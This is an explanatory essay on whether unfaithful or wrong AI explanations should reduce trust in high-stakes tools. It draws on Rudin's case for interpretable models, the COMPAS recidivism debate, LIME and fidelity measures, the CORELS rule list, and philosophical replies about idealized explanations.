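# How wrong explanations affect trust in high-stakes AI decisions

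## How AI systems explain decisions and how an explanation can be wrong

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. These systems take in data about a case, such as a patient's scan or a defendant's record, and return a prediction that a doctor or judge may act on. Many are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they reach an output, either because the calculation has too many interacting parts or because the maker keeps it secret. The calculation behind COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, is secret. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) use COMPAS to show why opacity matters, citing a finding by ProPublica reporters that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white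 defendants to be labelled high-risk.

Suppose a similar tool reads a defendant's record and returns the probability of rearrest within two years. The defendant is 23, has three prior arrests, has missed one court date and holds a steady job. The tool returns 0.70, which counts as high risk, and the judge wants to know why.

One way to avoid wrong explanations is to build a tool that the judge can read. If it were a points table, with one point per prior arrest and two for being under 25, anyone could redo the sum. Researchers call this an interpretable model, or glass box, and Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rule lists and linear formulas as the recognised types. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for such models, because explanations that misdescribe a black box limit trust in the black box too. An interpretable model's explanation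 is its actual calculation, so the two match by design, according to the survey of explainable AI for health care by Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious and want proof each time someone calls a model interpretable. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside a language model that many researchers read as a record of its reasoning until tests cast doubt on that.

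### Kinds of explanation

People cannot read a black-box model's reasons directly from its calculation, so a separate method, or the model itself in words, produces an explanation after the output. This is usually called a post-hoc explanation, and it can take several forms. *Explaining Models* (2019), for instance, describes an experiment with COMPAS data on how the style of an explanation affects people's judgment of a model's fairness.

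A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the black box. For the risk tool, it might be a single rule that rates defendants under 25 with two or more prior arrests as high risk and everyone else as low risk. A global surrogate imitates the tool across all defendants, while a local surrogate imitates it only for people who resemble the defendant whose score is being explained.

A list of influential features gives each input a number for how far it raised or lowered the score, for example prior arrests +0.25, age +0.15 and steady job −0.10. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to calculate these numbers: deleting an input and measuring how the output changes, measuring how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in an input, and averaging an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs (Shapley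 values, an idea from game theory). The numbers can also come from a local surrogate, so feature lists and local surrogates are often used together.

When the input is a picture, the same numbers are shown as a heat map. If the tool worked from a scan of the arrest report, the explanation would be the scan with some regions coloured, perhaps the box that holds the charge. Radiologists see the same kind of heat map laid over an X-ray.

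A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "If you had had one fewer arrest, your score would have been 0.45." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines it as a case where some variables take other values, everything else stays the same, and the score comes out different. Ideally, the change to the variables is as small as possible. Anyone who can run the tool on altered records can find a counterfactual, so the maker need not disclose the formula. But a counterfactual describes the tool, and a judge may learn nothing about crime from it. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts Capricorns. That person would trust you less if you had another star sign, but this is not evidence about Capricorns.

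Finally, a language model can write out the reasons for a decision, for example "The defendant's youth and repeated contact with police suggest an elevated risk." Sun distinguishes these free-text reasons from chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Sometimes the reasons come from a second model trained on explanations that people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this training rewards text that looks like a human explanation but does not guarantee that the text matches what the model that made the decision computed.

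### How LIME fits a local surrogate

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is among the best-known post-hoc methods, and it shows where the gap between explanation and model comes from. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. Applied to the defendant, it would go like this:

1. Describe the case as a few components that are present or absent: under 25, three or more prior arrests, a missed court date, a steady job.
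2. Make many altered copies of the defendant by switching off components at random.
3. Run the tool on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight for how closely it resembles the real defendant.
5. Fit a simple sum, with one number per component, that comes as near as it can to the tool's scores, with close copies counting most.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\mathrm{argmin}} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

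Here $x$ is the defendant, $f$ is the tool, $G$ is the family of simple models to choose from, and $g$ is one model in that family. "Argmin" means choosing the model with the smallest total penalty, which has two parts.

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the candidate disagrees with the tool near this defendant. Each copy adds the squared gap between the tool's score and the candidate's, multiplied by the closeness weight $\pi_x$. For example, if a near copy has weight 0.9, and the tool scores it 0.70 and the candidate 0.60, it adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the loss. A remote copy with weight 0.05, which the tool scores 0.20 and the candidate 0.60, adds 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008. The second gap is four times as large but adds less to the loss because the copy is farther from the defendant.

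The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it a hard cap by setting it to zero for up to $K$ components and to infinity beyond that. Without the cap, the surrogate could grow too complex for anyone to read.

No simple sum will fit the tool's behaviour well if that behaviour is highly irregular even for cases close to the defendant's. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring the local fit and showing it to the user. The random copies can also cause errors. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to them, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists instability, where the same data and model can yield different reasons on different runs, among the common faults of AI explanations.

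### Fidelity and plausibility

Nothing in the LIME formula refers to what any defendant went on to do. The surrogate's target is the tool, mistakes included. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is the name for how truly an explanation describes what the model computed, and for a surrogate the simplest measure is a count. Guidotti and colleagues define it as an ordinary accuracy score with the black box's outputs in place of the true answers. Take ten defendants:

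| Defendant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | high | high | high | high | high | low | low | low | low | low |
| Surrogate | high | high | high | high | low | low | low | low | low | low |
| Rearrested | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The surrogate matches the tool on every defendant except number 5, so its fidelity is 9/10, or 90 percent. Its accuracy is 8/10, compared with 7/10 for the tool, because the tool was wrong about defendant 5 and the surrogate was right. But the surrogate's explanation for defendant 5 is completely wrong, because it gives reasons for a low score when the tool gave a high one.

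A fidelity figure also needs a baseline for comparison. If the tool had labelled nine of the ten low, a surrogate that always answered low would reach 90 percent without explaining anything. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found a similar problem when they checked highlighted words in tweets. They cut each tweet down to four words and tested whether their most accurate classifier still gave it the same label. It did so 98 percent of the time when an explanation method had chosen the words and 74 percent of the time when the words were random.

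Two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. The surrogate above might use age and arrests while the tool uses postcode. If both methods give the same results for these defendants, counting matching outputs will not reveal the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this count assumes that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Markus and colleagues therefore divide fidelity into soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if what it contains is true of the model, and complete if it contains enough to work out the output. "Prior arrests raised the score" may be sound but leave out half the calculation.

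The judge cannot see any of this in the explanation and can assess only its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and illustrate the danger with a judge who is given a recidivism score.

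An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

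### Three different things that can be wrong

People often say that "the AI got it wrong" about three separate failures.

*The output is wrong.* The tool labels the defendant high risk, but the defendant is not rearrested. One such case does not prove a score of 0.70 wrong, because three in ten people with that score would be expected to avoid rearrest. Showing that the scores are inaccurate requires validation, which means testing the tool on many cases with known outcomes.

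*The explanation misdescribes the model.* For example, a printout might list prior arrests as the reason for a person's risk score when the model calculated the score mainly from age. This is called an unfaithful explanation, and a reader could not detect the error from the case file.

An explanation is incorrect when it misstates the facts, such as when a printout lists five prior arrests but the record shows three. A lawyer with the file can catch this error quickly.

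An explanation can be unfaithful to the model, factually false, or based on faulty model reasoning, and each problem can occur without the others. If a clerk enters five arrests instead of three, the tool computes with five, and an explanation that cites five arrests is faithful but factually false. An explanation can also be faithful and factually accurate while exposing a fault in the model's reasoning. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right 94 percent of the time, but LIME indicated that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers.

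Researchers' terms do not clearly separate different kinds of explanation error. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "correctness" to mean faithfulness to the model, which they note users cannot verify in practice. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) study explanations that do not fit the predicted answer, a mismatch that a knowledgeable person might notice. An experiment with errors that people can spot may not predict how they respond to errors that they cannot.

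With that caution, it helps to cross the quality of the advice with the quality of the explanation. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, did so for a study in which 136 people identified birds with AI help, and every participant saw three images from each cell. For the risk tool the grid looks like this:

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
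|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | The judge has good reason to follow the score | Doubt about the explanation may cost the judge a good score |
| **Wrong advice** | The explanation may expose the mistake | A convincing explanation may hide the mistake |

The right-hand column matters most for trust. When the advice is right and the explanation is wrong, only the explanation is at fault, so a loss of trust can be traced to it, and one can ask whether the loss was deserved. When both are wrong, the danger is that a convincing explanation may lead the judge to accept a bad score. The left-hand column is needed for comparison, because without it nobody could distinguish the effect of a wrong explanation from the effect of having any explanation. The grid puts unfaithful and factually incorrect explanations in the same column, so for most studies one useful question is which kind the experimenters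 used.

### Trust and reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, a judge may dislike a risk tool but follow it because the court expects it.

People's willingness to use an AI adviser also depends on whether it would only advise them or act for them. Park and colleagues gave 121 people three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40 percent of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite decision. When asked about new tasks, participants refused all three advisers 12 percent of the time for a consultation and 38 percent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

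Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Papenmeier and colleagues used one with 19 items, which covered qualities such as how reliable and predictable the system seemed. To measure reliance, most experimenters have people decide alone, then show them the system's advice and let them decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this two-step design. It yields an agreement fraction (how often the final decision matches the advice) and a switch fraction (how often people change their minds after seeing the advice). Neither fraction measures whether people were wise to follow the advice.

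A measure of reliance has to take into account who was right. Suppose a judge works through old cases whose outcomes are known. In ten of them, the judge's first view is wrong and the tool is right, and the judge switches to the tool's answer in six. That is a relative AI reliance of 6/10. In five others, the judge is right at first and the tool is wrong, and the judge keeps the right answer in two, for a relative self-reliance of 2/5. The remaining three are cases of overreliance, which means following wrong advice. Many studies also count cases as overreliance when the person had already made the same mistake as the tool before seeing its advice, so the advice changed nothing. Morrison and colleagues split each of these counts by whether the explanation was right, to show whether wrong explanations lead people to reject good advice or follow bad advice.

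Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and also counted how often people abandoned a correct label for the classifier's incorrect one. The trust that participants reported did not match the trust they showed, so a study that measures only one may not be a reliable guide to the other. Most of the evidence also comes from people with little at stake. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers.

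Trust in an AI system should be calibrated, meaning high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. If validation shows that the risk tool is right about nine in ten defendants over 40 and six in ten under 25, a judge with calibrated trust will rely on it for a 50-year-old and read a 23-year-old's file with more care. Researchers can use a questionnaire to find out whether trust fell after a wrong explanation. To judge whether it should have fallen, they also need to know how often the tool is wrong in similar cases and whether wrong explanations tend to accompany wrong scores.

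## The argument that unfaithful explanations undermine trust in the system

The best-known case against explaining black boxes comes from Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, who has built interpretable models for medicine, criminal justice, lending and the power grid. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the argument in a paper that a journal published in 2019. It has five steps:

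1. An explanation that captured everything a black box computes would be equal to the black box. People could use the explanation to make the predictions and throw the black box away.
2. So any explanation that has to sit beside a black box must misdescribe it for some inputs.
3. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time.
4. The user does not know which explanations belong to that tenth, and so cannot trust any one of them.
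5. A user who cannot tell whether the explanation is correct cannot tell whether to trust the model either.

Step 1 works well for a global surrogate, which is meant to stand in for the whole model, but less well for explanations that describe only part of a model. "With one fewer arrest, the score would have been 0.45" can be exactly true of the risk tool, but nobody could replace the tool with that sentence. Rudin gives a similar example in an appendix, a lending model made of hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. The bank can show an applicant the single condition that applied, and that short explanation is completely faithful. The bank can read the condition directly from this model because it is a glass box, but a neural network contains no such list of conditions.

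Rudin argues that partial explanations often leave out too much. In one of the paper's examples, a heat map shows which parts of a picture a network used to assess whether it contained a Siberian husky. The heat map for "transverse flute" on the same picture looks almost identical. Both may be accurate, but neither shows how the network used those pixels. With counterfactuals, the lender does not know which change would be easier for a refused applicant, who might qualify by cutting debt by $5,000 and raising savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Partial explanations may therefore avoid the errors that a complete explanation of a black box will contain, but still not be very useful.

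Step 5 is the most disputed. Philosophers reply that approximations can be useful and that testing can justify trust without any explanation. The wording is also a problem, because Rudin asks whether users can know "for certain" that an explanation is correct. Judges and doctors are rarely certain, and they act on evidence that makes a conclusion more or less likely. Whether explanations that are correct 90 percent of the time are useless to them is partly a matter of calculation.

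### Matching outputs for different reasons

Step 3 understates how wrong explanations can be, because a surrogate can match the model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's second argument illustrates this with tools that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could predict such a tool's scores quite well from race. It could then produce the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the tool never received the person's race.

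Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when ProPublica reporters investigated COMPAS. They fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each input contributes to a result, to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Race still made a large difference after they accounted for age, criminal history and sex, and they concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) repeated the regression on slightly modified data and also found a large effect of race, but they disagree with ProPublica about what that effect means.

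ProPublica's regression assumed that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this assumption. According to the maker's documentation, only current age and age at first arrest can lower a COMPAS score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier record, and if the documentation is right, those lowest scores should lie on a straight line. But their decline slows with age. The general score falls by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from there to 50, and 0.021 after that. Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger than white ones, so a regression that misestimates the effect of age can easily attribute the difference in scores to race.

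They then subtracted the estimated effect of age from each score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506 for boosted decision trees and from 0.533 to 0.524 for random forests. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

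That conclusion is less secure than their criticism of ProPublica. All four methods they tried predicted the remainder slightly better with race than without it, but none predicted it well. The data also lacked the answers to all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that feed into the general score. One item is about how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage, and the answer could act as a stand-in for race. The three researchers acknowledge that only the maker could verify their reconstruction, which is itself an outsider's explanation of a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a later survey, still describes the role of race in COMPAS as unclear. So the researchers showed that ProPublica's inference does not follow, but not that its conclusion is false.

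Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that the equation in its practitioner's guide was an informal description, not a technical one. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took this as a sign that COMPAS transforms age in some way that the guide leaves out. Anyone with the formula could have quickly checked whether it does.

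ProPublica's other finding, the racial gap in high-risk labels among people who did not reoffend, does not depend on a surrogate because it comes from comparing scores with outcomes, not from a claim about how COMPAS calculates the scores. Rudin and colleagues dispute what the gap means, arguing that a model that used only age would look just as unfair by that measure.

Part of Rudin's proposed fix for unfaithful explanations is to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends". A judge would then be less likely to read one as a description of how the model works.

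### What a 90 percent explanation is worth

Suppose that a risk tool reasons badly in 5 percent of cases, for example by relying on which form the clerk used. Suppose also that a faithful explanation always exposes bad reasoning and always looks fine when the reasoning is good. Fidelity is 90 percent, and unfaithful explanations are spread evenly over all cases. A thousand cases then divide like this:

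| | Tool reasons well | Tool reasons badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Unfaithful explanation** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

What the judge can learn depends on how the 100 unfaithful explanations look. If they all look wrong, the judge sees 145 wrong-looking explanations, because 45 faithful ones also expose bad reasoning. The tool reasoned badly in 50 of them, or 34 percent, and the judge cannot tell whether the fault lies in the tool or in the explanation. Rudin and colleagues make the same complaint in the 2021 survey, where they describe how hard it is to troubleshoot two models at once. But 34 percent is still about seven times the 5 percent the judge started with, and at 99 percent fidelity it rises to 84 percent.

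If the unfaithful explanations all look fine, the judge sees 955 fine-looking explanations, five of which hide bad reasoning. The chance that any one of them hides bad reasoning is about 0.5 percent, a tenth of what it was before the judge read anything.

In general, let $b$ be the share of cases in which the tool reasons badly, $f$ the fidelity, and $q$ the share of unfaithful explanations that look wrong. Then

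$$P(\text{bad reasoning} \mid \text{looks wrong}) = \frac{b\,[f + (1-f)\,q]}{b f + (1-f)\,q}$$

With $b$ at 5 percent, the results are:

| Chance that the tool reasoned badly | All unfaithful explanations look wrong | Half look wrong | All look fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation looks wrong, 90% fidelity** | 34% | 50% | 100% |
| **Explanation looks wrong, 99% fidelity** | 84% | 91% | 100% |
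| **Explanation looks fine, 90% fidelity** | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| **Explanation looks fine, 99% fidelity** | 0% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

On these assumptions, low fidelity weakens the evidence that an explanation provides but does not eliminate it, so step 5 is too strong. Rudin comes close to granting this in a medical example. A neural network that read chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the X-ray machine rather than the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem.

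These assumptions favour explanations, however, and the most important is that unfaithful explanations are spread evenly across cases. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, say that explanations tend to fail on difficult cases, which are close to the line between two outputs. If the tool also reasons badly on those cases, the unfaithful explanations will be concentrated where the judge most needs faithful ones. If overall fidelity stays at 90 percent but half of the 50 badly reasoned cases have unfaithful explanations that look fine, the chance of bad reasoning behind a fine-looking explanation rises from 0.5 percent to 2.6 percent. If all 50 have them, every explanation looks fine and the chance is 5 percent, the same as with no explanation. The explanations are then worthless as a check on the tool, as Rudin argues, although nine in ten are faithful. The fidelity figure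 is the same in each situation, so someone also has to find out which cases have the unfaithful explanations.

Readers also miss bad reasoning that faithful explanations expose. Suppose the judge recognises it in only two thirds of those explanations, and the unfaithful ones are evenly spread and look fine. The chance of bad reasoning behind a fine-looking explanation is then about 2.1 percent. Perfect fidelity, even from a glass box, would lower it only to 1.7 percent, because most of the danger comes from the reader overlooking what a faithful explanation shows.

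A judge may also be suspicious of some faithful explanations of sound reasoning. If this happens with one in ten of them, a wrong-looking explanation again means bad reasoning only about a third of the time, even when every unfaithful explanation looks fine. The less often a tool reasons badly, the more likely it is that a wrong-looking explanation is an unfaithful explanation of sound reasoning. If 90 percent of explanations are faithful and all the unfaithful ones look wrong, a wrong-looking explanation signals bad reasoning only 9 percent of the time for a tool that reasons badly in 1 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent of the time for a tool that does so in 20 percent of cases.

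### The CORELS rule list

Rudin's remedy, interpretable models, is only attractive if they predict about as well as black boxes, and COMPAS became the test case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, with Rudin among them, wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. From the Broward County records it produced this one:

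- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict rearrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
- Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

Those rules are the entire model. CORELS scores each possible list by its error rate plus a penalty for every rule. With the penalty that Angelino and colleagues used for most of this work, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be included. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS calculates the best score that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If that score is worse than that of the best list found so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When no lists are left to check, CORELS has proved that no list scores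 better for those data and that penalty.

Angelino and colleagues took the records of 7,214 people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 6,907 with no missing data. They divided these records into ten parts. For each part, they fitted a rule list to the other nine and tested it on that part. For comparison, they treated a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of rearrest. The rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0 percent. Results varied by nearly two percentage points between parts, so the two were about equally accurate. Random forests and other complex methods did no better than the rule lists.

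The evidence for the tie is limited because it comes from one county and reduces COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no, which discards any information in the finer scores. COMPAS is also an unusual black box because, as Rudin notes, experts designed it by hand and, judging from its documentation, people could follow it if the company published it. The comparison with COMPAS therefore shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy in Broward County, while the comparison with random forests is better evidence on whether complexity improves it.

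Both COMPAS and the rule lists were wrong for about a third of the people they scored, so the rule list's perfect fidelity did not make it more accurate. It also has nearly the same racial gaps as COMPAS, with more false alarms among Black defendants and more missed rearrests among white defendants. Angelino and colleagues can at least say where the gaps may come from, because the list contains only age, sex and prior offences. Black defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 prior crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. When the researchers offered race to the program as a possible input, none of the best lists used it.

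### Does criminal justice lose accuracy with a glass box?

Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin call it a myth that people must choose between a model they can understand and a model that predicts well, though many lawyers and computer scientists assume this. They base their argument on a distinction between tabular data, whose items mean something by themselves, such as a person's age or number of arrests, and raw data, such as pixels, sound waves and long stretches of text. They say that neural networks are the best technique for raw data, but that most modern methods, including very simple ones, do about equally well on tabular data.

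For tabular data, there is good evidence that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid in which the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it exposed mistakes in the records. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, built an interpretable model instead, lost no accuracy and won a prize. Garrett and Rudin cite *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), which Rudin co-wrote, as finding that a set of interpretable tools outperformed both COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor checklist that courts use before trial. Much of this evidence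 comes from Rudin's own group, but Angelino and colleagues cite work by others, including Tollenaar and van der Heijden in 2013, that found no advantage for complex models in predicting reoffending.

Rudin has a theory about why simple models do so well. Whether someone is rearrested depends on a great deal that no database records, so many different models will come close to the best achievable accuracy. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. The theory gives less reason to expect a readable model when the data contain almost everything needed to find the answer, as when software has to recognise a face in a clear photograph.

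Garrett and Rudin go further and argue that black boxes do worse in criminal justice, because the records are full of errors that nobody can trace through a hidden calculation. They report that 45 percent of the cases examined by Virginia's sentencing commission lacked the defendant's gender, and that 49 percent of its drug cases did not record the type of drug. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three has a 3 percent chance. The contrast with COMPAS is smaller than Rudin suggests, because its score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the questionnaire's 137 items, as Rudin and colleagues accepted in 2020 after Northpointe objected. At the same error rate, the chance of a mistake in those items is at most 23 percent.

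A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after someone had entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He later found the error, but he could not show that it had changed his score because he could not see how the score was calculated. According to Rudin and colleagues, this is why access to the inputs was not enough to help him. With a rule list, he could have worked out the corrected prediction himself.

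### A right to a glass box

In 2018 Rudin suggested two possible mandates for high-stakes decisions. The first would forbid organisations from deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker mandate would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that buyers could see what they gain by giving up an explanation they can check.

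Garrett and Rudin turned this into a proposed legal right for criminal cases. They want judges and legislators to presume that any AI used to investigate or convict someone must be interpretable, and to require validation. A government would have to show something like a compelling interest to use a black box. National security might justify keeping parts of a model from the public, provided that independent researchers examine it and defence lawyers still get an interpretable model. A black box might also be allowed if it were much more accurate and the government could show why no interpretable model would do. In that case they would accept post-hoc explanations. They base the right on the constitutional guarantees of a fair trial, though courts have mostly allowed black boxes so far.

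The proposed right to a glass box would shift the burden of proof to the state, which would have to justify keeping a risk tool closed. At present, a defendant who wants to see inside one often has to explain why. The change seems reasonable for risk scores, since the state would give up little or no accuracy.

### Faces, images and language

Criminal justice also uses AI on raw data, where the case for glass boxes is much weaker because a points table cannot work directly from images or text. Police run photographs through face-recognition systems. Forensic laboratories use software to search image databases for possible matches to a fingerprint, which an examiner then compares by eye. People also increasingly ask language models to read and summarise documents.

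Rudin replies that neural networks can be built so that people can see how they reach their answers. One design, nicknamed "This looks like that", adds a final layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from its training. To identify a bird, it might match the head to that of a known clay-colored sparrow and the throat to another sparrow's throat, then add up the similarities. These comparisons are part of the calculation, not an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks are harder to train but about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from, and the 2021 survey reports the same of several other designs, even on the hardest image benchmarks.

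This reply shows that some image classifiers can become more readable with little loss, but not that they can become as transparent as the rule list. The layers that convert pictures into a form that can be compared are still an ordinary neural network, so a person can see that the network rated two throats as similar but not why. The 2021 survey itself separates fully interpretable models from partly interpretable ones and favors the former where possible. Bird photographs also differ greatly from the blurred faces in security footage, and matching one face against millions is a different task from sorting pictures into species.

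Language models have even fewer glass-box alternatives. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are very large neural networks, and no glass-box model comes close to them at reading or writing text. Most of the methods Sun described in 2026 explain a black box rather than replace it. Garrett and Rudin's claim that criminal justice loses no accuracy with a glass box therefore holds for risk scores but has not been established for faces or text.

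Garrett and Rudin partly anticipated this in 2024, when they wrote that new systems might soon have a powerful advantage even in criminal justice and would probably be black boxes. As long as no glass-box version of face recognition exists, they endorse the decision of several dozen American localities to stop using it. Their position is consistent, but it means giving up whatever accuracy the technology offers. An agency unwilling to give that up is left with a black box, and whether to trust the explanations that come with it is again a practical question.

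### Interpretable models can also lower trust

One principle in the 2021 survey is that an interpretable model may lead people to distrust it, because it gives them what they need to make up their own minds. People often recommend interpretable models as a way to increase trust in AI, but Rudin does not. A judge who reads the CORELS list will notice that it ignores the current charge, and may decide to give the list little weight. COMPAS's risk scores also ignore the current charge, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that. In the 2020 exchange with Northpointe, Rudin and colleagues said they were not recommending the CORELS rule for use, but making the point that people can criticise it because they can see it.

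The defendant from the earlier examples, who is 23 and has three prior arrests, illustrates how far that criticism extends. If the arrests count as prior offences, the second rule in the list applies and the prediction is rearrest, regardless of the missed court date and the steady job. If nothing else changes, the prediction switches to no rearrest on the defendant's 24th birthday.

The list also depends on the sample. Of the ten lists that Angelino and colleagues fitted, seven resembled a version in which the rule about two or three priors stopped at age 22, which would have predicted no rearrest for this defendant. The other three resembled a version that extended the rule to age 25 and would have predicted rearrest. Rudin regards this kind of instability as an advantage, since experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. A defence lawyer might see it as a reason to give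 the prediction no weight, and could show this in court because the whole model fits on a single sheet of paper.

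## Two replies from useful approximation and from testing

Rudin argues that an explanation which misdescribes a black box is a poor guide to it, and that people without a good explanation cannot tell whether to trust the model. Some philosophers of science reject the first claim, because scientists learn a great deal from descriptions they know to be false. Other writers reject the second, because they think trust in a model should come from tests of how often it is right, whether or not anyone can explain it.

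### Explanations as idealizations

An idealization is a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats the molecules as if they had no effect on one another. They do, but under ordinary conditions the effect hardly changes the pressure, and learning the law improves students' understanding of gases. According to *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that explanations such as LIME's are idealizations of this kind.

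Fleisher grants that LIME's simple sum works nothing like a neural network and sometimes gives a different output. But the ideal gas law also describes a process that doesn't happen in any real gas, and it sometimes gives the wrong pressure. If those two faults prevented a model from providing understanding, much of physics wouldn't provide it either.

A false description can also be plain wrong, so Fleisher looks for three signs that a falsehood is useful. Suppose LIME produced the feature list for the 23-year-old defendant, which gives numbers to prior arrests, age and the steady job but not to the missed court date. The list is simple enough for a judge to use. Leaving out the missed date marks it as something the judge can ignore, much as the gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero. The list also isolates the pattern in how the tool treats people much like this defendant, ignoring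 what it does with everyone else. Biologists do something similar when they model vampire bats, which feed blood to hungry neighbours, as an infinite population that reproduces asexually, in order to isolate the long-run benefit of returning favours.

Fleisher treats these signs as evidence, not proof, and admits that explanation methods often disagree about which inputs matter and can be manipulated. Fleisher therefore concludes only that an explanation can be unfaithful and still give real understanding. This answers the claim that unfaithful explanations are useless in principle, but a judge cannot use it to determine whether a particular explanation is any good.

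Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reached a similar view in 2019 by separating explanation from understanding. Philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can meet that requirement for a black box's decisions. The standard for understanding is less strict. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but passengers can find their way with it if the lines, stations and intersections are right. Páez adds that users must know where an approximation holds and where it breaks down. Otherwise, Páez and Rudin agree, it may mislead them, and if they come to see it as deceitful, they may stop trusting the original model.

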